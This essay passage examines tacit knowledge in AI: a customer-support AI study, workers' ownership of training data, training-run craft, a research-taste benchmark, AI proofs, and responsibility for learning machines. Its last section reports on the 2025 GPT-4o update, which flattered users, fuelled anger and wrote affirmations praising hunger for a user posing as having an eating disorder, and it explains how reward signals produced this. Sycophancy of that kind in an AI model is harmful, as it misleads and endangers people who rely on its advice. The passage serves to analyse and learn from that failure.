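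### Learning from the best agents' chats

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) is the best-known study of such a tool. It covers 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software company. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, most of which the agent spent working out what was wrong. The best agents asked more questions before offering a solution. Managers were short of time and often told the other agents only to reduce their handling time.

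An outside AI firm built the tool on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The firm trained the model further on past chats, labelled with whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. It made the chats of top performers count for more. It also trained the model to favour replies that showed empathy or gave the right technical documents. During live chats, the tool suggested replies that only the agent could see. Agents could ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

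The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, because only two people were available to train agents in its use. The gradual rollout let the researchers compare agents who had the tool with others who didn't have it yet. A simple comparison would have misled them. Agents who never got the tool solved 1.7 problems an hour and agents using it solved 2.5, but the second group had already been solving 2.0 before they got it. The researchers therefore estimated

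$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\,\text{AI}_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of problems that agent $i$ solved per hour in month $t$. $\delta_t$ covers anything that affected everyone that month, such as tax season. $\alpha_i$ is the agent's usual level, and $X_{it}$ accounts for time in the job. $\text{AI}_{it}$ is 1 once the agent has the tool and 0 before, so $\beta$ is the tool's effect, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. Suppose one agent goes from 2.0 to 2.5 problems per hour after getting the tool, while a similar agent without it goes from 2.0 to 2.2 over the same months. The tool's estimated effect is then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 problems per hour.

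| Agents | Change in problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| All | +0.30 (15%) |
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36%) |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change |
| Less than a month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | No effect |

After two months, new agents who had the tool from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour. Agents without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate. Among the most skilled agents, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool's recommended replies distracted these agents, or tempted them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

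Managers chose who got the tool first, which could have biased the results if they favoured people who were about to improve. To check this, the researchers used the date the tool first reached an agent's team instead of the agent's own date. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.55 problems an hour.

### Did the best agents' skill reach the others?

If the tool passed on the top performers' skill, weaker agents should have begun to write more like them. The researchers turned the text of the chats into vectors and measured cosine similarity,

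$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Without the tool, the similarity between the most and least skilled agents was 0.55. With it, the figure rose to 0.61. An agent's own chats from different months scored only 0.67, so the tool closed about half of the gap between comparing two agents and comparing an agent with themselves. The weaker agents' writing changed more than the stronger agents' did.

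The researchers call this evidence suggestive, since the mix of customers' problems can also change the text. Agents will also sound more alike if they all accept the same suggestions, even if none of them has learned anything.

The tool's ability didn't come only from the top performers. The agents' English, especially in the Philippines, became more like that of native speakers of American English, and GPT-3 had probably learned much of that from ordinary web pages. The tool also linked to the company's technical documents, which people had written. The AI firm could have measured how much the best agents contributed by building a second version that weighted every agent's chats equally and comparing the two.

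The results for different kinds of problem suggest that pooling many agents' chats mattered as well. The tool shortened chats about the most common subjects, payroll and account access, by around 10%, chats about moderately rare subjects by 14%, and chats about the rarest by 11%. Any one agent sees few of the moderately rare problems, but thousands of agents together see enough to train a model. On those problems, the tool could contain more knowledge than any individual agent whose chats it was trained on.

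### When the tool went down

The tool sometimes failed for minutes or hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. These failures let the researchers see how agents who were used to the suggestions managed without them.

During outages, the agents still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than they had before they used the tool. Agents who lost the tool a month after getting it were not much faster than before, but those who lost it after three months were. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, while those who had mostly ignored them were no faster, even after months of access.

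The benefit did not vanish when the tool stopped, as it should have if the tool had merely done part of the work. The simplest explanation is that the agents had learned some of the skill stored in the weights. They had tried a suggested question or phrase, seen how the customer reacted, and kept using it. Like the chess champions, they learned from examples, without being given a rule.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the overall gain. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy. Chats were only 10% to 15% shorter than before when the tool was working, so taken literally, the figures would mean that agents did better without it. It seems more likely that chats during outages differed in some way, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. They also had to rely on chat length because they couldn't tell which chats had solved the problem, and a short chat may just be a hurried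 one. Agents also chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so those who followed them closely might have improved anyway.

### Practice and dependence

The opposite worry is that people who always receive an answer never learn to find one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which people who followed GPS directions learned less about finding their way than people who used a map.

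The support agents kept practising in a way that a driver following GPS doesn't. They rejected most suggestions, and even when the tool was working, it offered none in 30% to 40% of their chats. The outage result may therefore not hold for a tool that writes every reply or handles customers by itself. It also comes from agents who had previously done the job without the tool. Agents who had it from their first day have no earlier performance to compare with, and they are most at risk of never acquiring the skill.

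There is some reason for concern about the most skilled agents. They followed more suggestions over time, at about the same rate as everyone else, even though the quality of their chats had slipped. This shows reliance on the tool but not deskilling, because they might have returned to their old standard as soon as they worked without it. The main outage comparison doesn't show which is true, because it groups agents by how closely they followed suggestions, not by skill.

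More recent work doesn't resolve the conflict. In the 2026 tutoring experiments described earlier, novices improved by studying a language model's descriptions of expert tutors. But they were training deliberately and had time to study, while a support agent has a customer waiting. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, includes a survey in which 77% of agents agreed that an AI assistant's suggestions made them faster and 64% agreed that the suggestions were good. Agents could give those answers whether they were learning from the tool or had come to depend on it.

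Following suggestions is thus associated with learning in one group and with slightly worse work in another, possibly because people learn from a suggestion only when it is better than what they would have written. A company could test this by switching the tool off for randomly chosen agents for a week every few months, then comparing how many problems they solved with how many were solved by colleagues who had never used it.

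Deskilling would eventually harm the tool too, because its makers keep training it on top agents' chats. If those agents stop inventing replies, new versions will have less to learn from. The researchers found no sign of this in their data. Agents who got a later version gained as much in their first month as those who started with an earlier one.

### A skill from neither the designers nor the machine

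The support tool learned its skill from the chats of support agents who already had it. The engineers who built the tool didn't know how to fix a payroll problem or calm a customer, and the network didn't discover this by itself, the way AlphaZero discovered its chess. Asking whether the skill is in the weights or in the designers' heads therefore leaves out the agents. They still have the skill, but they lose the advantage of being among the few who do.

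Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, trace how a single piece of judgement ends up in a model's weights. A support worker rejects an AI reply and grants a customer an exception for hardship. The company logs the correction, and a quality team turns it into an example of a good reply. At this stage the company can still find the example, see who wrote it and delete it. Engineers then pair the rejected reply with the good one and use such pairs to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a language model. They can delete the whole adapter, but they can't remove one worker's contribution to it. The adapter may then become part of the next assistant, which the company can keep using after the worker has left.

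A worker would find it much harder than a songwriter to prove what the weights contain. GEMA's lawyers could ask the model for a chorus and compare its output with the original. But the support tool learned that phrases like "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" go with good results, and nobody can claim to have written that sentence first.

The skill isn't plainly the worker's own property either. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that workers develop their judgement with help from colleagues, clients and the employer's resources, and that the employer also pays for the infrastructure and has duties of confidentiality to its customers. An employer can also argue that it has already paid for the chats through wages. The best reply is that those wages were for helping customers, not for producing training data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that support agents now produce such data as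 well, which makes top performers more valuable to the firm, and suggest that firms may need to pay people for contributing it.

Under the existing pay system, the tool could even lower the pay of the best agents, whose chats it learned from. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay. They thought the tool might have raised bonuses for a time, but said companies commonly raise targets when too many agents meet them. The tool did little to improve the best agents' own numbers, so a higher target could leave them with smaller bonuses.

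*Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* calls technology that narrows the gap between experts and others "expertise-leveling", and says that only technology that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. The support tool seems to be mostly expertise-leveling, but one manager reported that some contact centres now have skilled agents review the AI's suggestions and write better ones, which is a new task.

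### Selling the data alone or together

One remedy is to let workers own and sell the data from their work. In *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), 70% of the workers who had learned how employers can train AI on such data favoured this right. The paper's economic model shows how the right can backfire.

Suppose two agents, A and B, know much the same things. An AI system trained on either agent's chats is worth 8 to the firm, and one trained on both is worth 10. If B has sold, A's refusal would cost the firm only

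$$Q(A,B) - Q(B) = 10 - 8 = 2$$

where $Q$ is the value of the system. If A and the firm split that equally, A gets 1. B is in the same position, so the two agents receive 2 between them for a system worth 10. If they bargain together, their refusal would leave the firm with no system, so the whole 10 is at stake and an equal split gives them 5.

Agents lose money by selling their chats separately because the chats overlap. If two agents' chats were worth 5 each alone and 10 together, each agent would get 5 whether they sold separately or jointly. But half of all the chats in the support study were about payroll, taxes and account access, so thousands of agents could supply nearly the same examples. Each sale also harms colleagues, because a firm with a good AI system can more easily leave a post empty and can offer lower wages. Cullen and colleagues find that workers who own their data individually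 can end up worse off than if the AI didn't exist, while collective ownership leaves both workers and firms better off.

Retraining the system without one person's chats and measuring how much worse it gets is an unreliable way to share out the credit. If the chats overlap enough, removing almost any one agent's chats would barely affect performance, even though the system would have learned nothing about the job without all the agents' chats. Aspen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Human Intellectual Autonomy and the Future of Work* raises the idea of giving workers a share in systems trained only on their data, but also says one person's contribution would probably be hard to isolate.

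Workers who bargain collectively don't have to negotiate a price for each person with the firm, but they still have to divide the money among themselves. A top performer may well object to an equal share, and the model leaves out such disputes within a union. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that groups negotiate over more than pay, including limits on what developers may later do with the data.

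Workers who get no say may hold back. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes a later version of the study by Cullen and colleagues, in which 971 people watched one of two videos about AI. Of those whose video explained that AI can learn from records of people's work, 41% turned down $10 for the use of their past survey answers, compared with 25% of the others. Survey answers are a weak proxy for professional skill, but the participants gave up real money. In the economic model, holding back can reduce output so much that even the firm loses, and it would then do better to promise not to train on its workers' data.

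*Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against a programme that records their computer use to train AI models. At Oracle, more than 600 dismissed workers asked for better severance terms, claiming that the company had used them to train AI systems before letting them go. If their account is right, Oracle already had what it needed from them, so they had less leverage than the Meta employees, who could still threaten to withhold their cooperation.

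## What the makers know: the craft of training and research judgement

The engineers who built the support tool knew how to train a network, though not how to fix a payroll problem. Training is a skill too, and the people who have it can put only some of it into words.

### Lasers and banister rail

The standard evidence for tacit knowledge in science comes from the TEA laser, which worked only if its builders kept one wire short. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in 1970. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes interviews at seven British laboratories that were building their own and at five in North America that helped pass on the technique. Collins could tell whether a laboratory had learned to build the laser by whether its laser worked.

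Nobody Collins spoke to had learned the technique from written sources alone, although several had tried and the sources included internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had the technique.

Secrecy accounts for part of this. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory said that an article always includes enough to show you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The knowledge they withheld wasn't tacit, because they could have written it down.

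The electrodes are better evidence, because the builders didn't know what mattered about them. One laboratory passed on a set of equations for the electrodes' shape, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. Another laboratory tried to machine them that precisely and couldn't. But a third had shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. One builder had four contradictory theories of how the device operated.

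Collins didn't rule out that someone might one day build the laser from published instructions alone. By 1974, one article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory decided to follow it, and began by phoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct.

### A training run's diary

Machine learning has something like that unusually detailed article. When Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, in 2022, it also published the team's logbook. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains that Meta did this to help other researchers build on the work. The logbook is 114 pages long and covers months of round-the-clock work by nine people, according to the forum post *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*.

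In principle, OPT-175B learned the way the digit network did, by moving each weight against its slope. But training took two months on 992 processors, and hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. For a manual restart, the team paused the run, found and removed faulty machines, and continued from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights.

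The loss also sometimes shot up when it should have been falling. The team noticed two warning signs. Activations in the last layer grew sharply, and a scaling factor collapsed towards zero. The program uses this factor because it stores slopes as 16-bit numbers, which are too coarse for very small values. It multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing the slopes and divides the factor out afterwards. If the results become too big to store, the program reduces the factor, so a collapse means that the numbers keep overflowing.

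The remedy was to go back to a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1, lower the learning rate and try again. Early in the run, the team also tightened gradient clipping, which limits how far one batch of text can move the weights. If $g$ is the list of slopes and $c$ the limit, the program replaces $g$ with

$$g \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

Slopes of $(0.6, 0.8)$ have length 1, so a limit of 1.0 leaves them unchanged. The team lowered the limit to 0.3, which would shrink these slopes to $(0.18, 0.24)$, and training became more stable. Other attempts failed, including a switch to a simpler version of gradient descent, which the team reversed when training soon stalled.

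Nobody derived any of this from a theory of why the loss was exploding. Other teams training models of similar size in 2022 also had loss spikes and dealt with them differently. BLOOM's developers rescaled the vectors that represent words, while GLM-130B's developers shrank the slopes for those vectors. As with the electrodes, it wasn't clear which details were necessary.

Anyone can now copy the number 0.3, but it is harder to learn from a logbook whether an odd-looking loss curve will recover by itself or the run needs a restart. Companies don't always trust this kind of judgement. OpenAI released a ChatGPT update in 2025 even though some testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

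Part of the craft has since become explicit enough to automate and to teach in classrooms. Training of Meta's later Llama 3 405B failed 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and software recovered from 99% of the failures. A lecture by Foreman (2026) at Argonne National Laboratory, *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, allots about 30 minutes to getting a run started and 60 to keeping it running, including automatic restarts. Much of what the OPT team did by hand therefore relied on what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which was tacit only in the weak sense that nobody had yet written it down properly.

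### Alchemy

Some machine learning researchers had complained about this well before OPT. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at NIPS, the field's main conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech, which they had written together, that machine learning had become alchemy.

Rahimi said that alchemists had contributed to metallurgy and glassmaking, but had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy might be good enough for a photo-sharing service, but people were beginning to use machine learning in health care. He described an engineer whose network's error rate had gone from under 25% to nearly 100% because another team had changed how the software rounded numbers. He also singled out batch normalisation, a popular method that rescales a network's activations during training. Its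 inventors had said that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", but Rahimi complained that nobody had shown this.

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers usually build things before anyone has a theory of them. People had steam engines before thermodynamics and telescopes before a proper theory of optics. He also thought the attitude was dangerous, because researchers had once neglected neural networks for over a decade when theory couldn't guarantee they would work.

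LeCun seems right about the history, but that doesn't really answer Rahimi and Recht's complaint. They wanted more simple experiments to find out why methods work, and weren't asking anyone to stop using the ones that do. Batch normalisation shows the value of such experiments. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues added random noise to a network to worsen the problem that batch normalisation was supposed to fix, and it still helped. This partly supports both sides, because the method was sound but the accepted explanation was probably wrong.

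### What a formula can predict

The alchemy charge fits some of what makers know much better than the rest. They have good formulas, called scaling laws, for how the loss falls as models and data sets grow. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

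$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large both became. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data.

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a very large model, on fairly little text. The formula suggested that a smaller model trained on more text would do better with about the same amount of computing, so DeepMind built one, Chinchilla.

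| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Cost of finite model | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Cost of finite data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests. The scaling formula behind it is fully explicit knowledge, since anyone can put numbers into it without having trained a network. Outsiders can also correct it. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from a published graph and found that the constants had been badly fitted.

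A scaling law assumes that the training run works, so it doesn't help the makers decide what to do when the loss explodes. Nor does it show what the network has learned. A predicted loss of 1.94 is an average over all kinds of text, and two models could share it even if only one of them places the Eiffel Tower in Paris. The makers can check that by asking the model, but how it arrives at an answer is mostly as obscure to them as to anyone else.

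So there is quite a lot in the designers' heads, but little of it is the knowledge that the network uses.

### Which experiment next?

Researchers also have to decide what to try next, and they often call a talent for this "taste". Taste seems like something that would stay in people's heads. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much of it AI models have.

Their published example, which isn't one of the test's eight tasks, is to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion. The text is raw web pages in nine languages, and the score is the resulting small model's loss, averaged so that every language counts equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and 12 million of Zulu. Equal shares would be about 55.5 million tokens each, so the model would train on all the Zulu text between four and five times. That may be too much repetition, and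 it may be better to give Zulu a smaller share or to focus first on removing spam. A researcher can test any of these ideas, but each test uses up some of a fixed budget.

To separate judgement from programming, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two roles. The "Researcher", either a person or the model being tested, describes an experiment in words. The "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, without being told whether the Researcher is human. Another model checks that each description doesn't leave research decisions to the Coder. Researchers get 40 hours on one H100, a processor commonly used for AI, spread over at most 120 hours of real time.

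The human Researchers were 24 experts with relevant experience, who were paid to study the literature beforehand and couldn't use AI to design experiments. The best human attempt on each task set the standard. The main measure is

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{processor hours the expert needed to reach score } s}{\text{processor hours the model needed to reach score } s}$$

where $s$ is the final score of whichever did worse, and the one that did worse counts as having used all 40 hours. If a model gets to the expert's final score in 20 hours, its multiplier is 2. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, got 0.07, which means that an expert could match its final result in about three hours.

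Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, at an average cost of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Every Researcher had the same Coder, processor and budget, so the difference between o1 and Opus 5.5 has to come from the models and how they use their thinking time. In that sense, some experimental judgement is now in the models' weights.

The 2.3 figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results vary greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks. "Best expert" means the best of about three people on each task, not the best of 24. The comparison with people is also indirect, because the method compares the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and then multiplies by how Opus 5.0 compared with the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn say they trust the upward trend more than any single model's figure.

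The tasks also suit machines because scoring is quick and reliable, which is rare in real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, so that models had to invent their own measure of progress, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. One would expect a drop, though with only four tasks this one could be chance, and the experts never attempted the harder version.

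A model classified 540 of the AI submissions to look for original ideas. It found no component that wasn't already in the literature, and none of the human submissions contained one either. Most people and most of the better models combined known methods, so the test measures a useful but fairly ordinary kind of judgement.

The transcripts show where the experts were still better. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied by chance alone, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. The experts' habit is easy to state, so a model's failure to follow it can't be because the knowledge is impossible to put into words. When the researchers made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it began writing down predictions in advance and listing conditions for stopping an experiment early, which are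 also habits a supervisor could teach in a sentence.

TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, which is hard to score partly because good researchers disagree about it. Anthropic built a set of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, each labelled with the proposal experienced researchers preferred, and estimates that a human researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

It is unclear where Opus 5.5 learned its judgement. Published papers are one likely source. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the improvement may be a by-product of general progress. If AI companies also train models on their own researchers' notes and experiments, those researchers are in much the same position as the support agents.

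### Proofs with nothing left out

The laser articles left something out, so it isn't surprising that readers couldn't build the laser from them. A complete mathematical proof includes every step, and a computer can check them all, yet people can still fail to understand it. In 2026 this became a practical problem.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that thousands of AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026).

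The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. An AI company can now produce a solution without the steps that made it valuable. They add that ideas from AI will never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to do the work of discussing, simplifying and teaching them.

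Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that long before AI, mathematics had grown beyond what one person could understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes thousands of pages, more than anyone can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that mathematicians will also interpret AI proofs in groups.

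They may well do so, but the example is less reassuring than it looks. People wrote each part of that classification and could answer questions about it, yet mathematicians have still spent decades rewriting the proof to make it easier to follow. An AI proof may start with nobody who can answer questions about it. This matters in practice because, as Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, people who lack understanding can't work out which questions they need answered, so a supply of correct answers is less useful to them than it seems.

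STOC's *Experimental Program* describes a Gemini-based tool that looked for technical mistakes in papers before authors submitted them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered it for the 2026 edition. Such a tool can help authors get their proofs right, but it doesn't test whether they understand them well enough to explain the paper.

Limiting how many papers people can submit doesn't test understanding either. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, limits submissions for 2027 to 20 per author, or one for authors new to the field, but someone could stay within either limit and still submit a paper they didn't understand.

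An examiner would learn more by picking a step in a proof and asking the author why it is there. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Terence Tao and other mathematicians want students to face stronger oral defences.

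## A ChatGPT update that flattered users: answering for behaviour nobody specified

The craft of training a model includes judging whether the finished model behaves well. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, even though some of the company's testers had doubts about it. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated feeling hungry, and ChatGPT wrote them.

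About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published two explanations, first a brief one in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then a more detailed one in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation, but left the weights as they were. On Monday it began replacing the updated weights with the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Nobody tried to find the flattery in the new weights and remove it. This is understandable, because editing a model's weights to change one fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, can also change what the model says about the Louvre.

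Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this behaviour. The company's Model Spec, a document that sets out in plain words how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

### Harmless changes that add up

After a model has learned to predict text, OpenAI trains it on examples of ideal replies and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Different signals measure whether a reply is correct, is safe, follows the Model Spec or pleases users, and the reply's total score is roughly a weighted sum of them.

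The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, it gave an early assessment that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

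A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one. Let $\Delta$ be the flattering reply's total reward minus the candid reply's. A common form of reinforcement learning penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, and if training runs to completion, the odds of flattery become

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

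where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Say that the odds start out even, that $\beta$ is 0.1, and that the old rewards favour the candid reply by 1. Three changes each add 0.4 to $\Delta$.

| Changes included | $\Delta$ | Flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | -1.0 | 0.005% |
| Any one | -0.6 | 0.2% |
| Any two | -0.2 | 12% |
| All three | +0.2 | 88% |

An engineer who tested each change separately would see flattery in about one reply in 400 and approve all three. The rewards add up, but the behaviour hardly changes until the total gets close to zero, when flattery quickly becomes common. OpenAI hasn't published its rewards, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. A change can contribute without rewarding flattery if it reduces the weight of the signal that was penalising it.

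The thumbs-up signal was the most obvious risk. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had shown in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and that reward models trained on people's preferences sometimes score the sycophantic answer higher. OpenAI had also been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

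### Good numbers and an uneasy feeling

Before a release, OpenAI tests the new model on fixed sets of questions, which it calls offline evaluations. The results for this update generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also runs A/B tests, in which it gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried this update seemed to like it.

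The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data OpenAI had just used to train the model. If users' approval was misleading as a reward, it was also misleading as a test of the result.

For the third check, experienced staff who know the Model Spec well spend time talking to each new model. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks" and says they involve "judgment and taste". For this update, no tester explicitly reported sycophancy. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

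The testers' impression that the model felt off looks like tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. They had noticed something real but couldn't say what it was, which made their complaint hard to weigh against quantitative results. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It released the update because users had reacted positively, and later called this "the wrong call".

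The testers' judgement looks more reliable in hindsight than the evidence at the time justified. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. If someone feels uneasy before every launch, the feeling doesn't help predict which launches will go wrong. The company could find out by having testers record a prediction before each release and checking it a month later. Their judgement needs that kind of track record if it is to be weighed against numerical results.

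OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems with personality, deception or reliability can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- The company will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It hadn't announced this one in advance because it expected people to notice little difference.

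### Can anyone be blamed for a machine that learns?

A well-known argument implies that nobody may be to blame for an episode like this. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. We can justly blame people for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Nobody can sufficiently predict or control what a learning machine will do.
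3. So there are harms caused by learning machines for which we can't justly blame anyone.

An ordinary machine's operating manual divides responsibility between its owner and its manufacturer. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the owner is responsible, and if it explodes, the manufacturer is. But a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns might one day leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour and make them miss an important meeting. The manufacturer never programmed that behaviour, and the lift has changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, so it must find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

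The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while people use them. GPT-4o's weights were fixed once OpenAI released it, so the company could test the finished model for as long as it liked. Matthias says that ordinary neural networks also reduce their makers' control, because testing is the only way to find out what is in them. That is broadly right, but a maker can still be blamed for testing badly.

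The foresight premise also needs care, because blame doesn't usually require predicting the specific harm. A dairy that skips its hygiene checks is at fault even if it doesn't know which customers will fall ill. OpenAI couldn't have predicted exactly what ChatGPT would say about a particular business plan, but it knew that sycophancy was a risk, had written a rule against it and had no release test for it.

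OpenAI had little control over individual replies but complete control over the launch. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without properly advertising the dangers, but adds that there may be no safer system to sell. OpenAI had a safer system, the version it went back to on Monday, and it had told users almost nothing about the new one. So even on Matthias's terms, OpenAI can be held responsible.

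OpenAI accepted as much when it wrote that interpreting users' feedback correctly was ultimately its own responsibility. It also ran the product itself, so there is no separate deployer to share the blame. Users are hard to blame too. The Munich court held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for song lyrics that simple prompts had produced. Similarly, someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan hasn't provoked flattery.

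### Choosing to release what you can't predict

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that if the head of a car company puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, that person can be blamed for the resulting accidents. They are less sure about blaming the engineers who develop the technology, because engineers have less say in such decisions. By the same reasoning, whoever approved the launch at OpenAI would be easier to blame than an engineer who added one reward signal and found that it tested well.

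The principle is too broad on its own. Every company that trains large models releases things it doesn't fully understand, so they would all be to blame before anything went wrong. There has to be a standard for how much care is enough. Simpson and Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame, provided the risk was as low as technology allowed and fairly spread. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI, and that engineers shouldn't settle it alone. They point out that courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying only on what other doctors consider acceptable.

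The GPT-4o update seems to fail even the more lenient standard. OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems, such as models that mirror their users and users who become emotionally dependent, but the company hadn't made this work part of its release checks. A test was feasible, and OpenAI added one soon afterwards.

If makers can't specify behaviour line by line, their duty must be to test, monitor and correct it. OpenAI tested this update badly but monitored and corrected it fairly well, since it noticed the problem within days and had a working older version ready. But correction can't undo a decision that someone made over the weekend on ChatGPT's advice. Monitoring also works less well for flattery than for most faults, because users may like being flattered.

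### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the term "responsibility gap" covers at least four problems, which need different remedies. The last column applies their categories to GPT-4o.

| Gap | What is missing | In the GPT-4o case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone we can fairly blame | Small for the company. Larger for individuals, since each change passed its own test |
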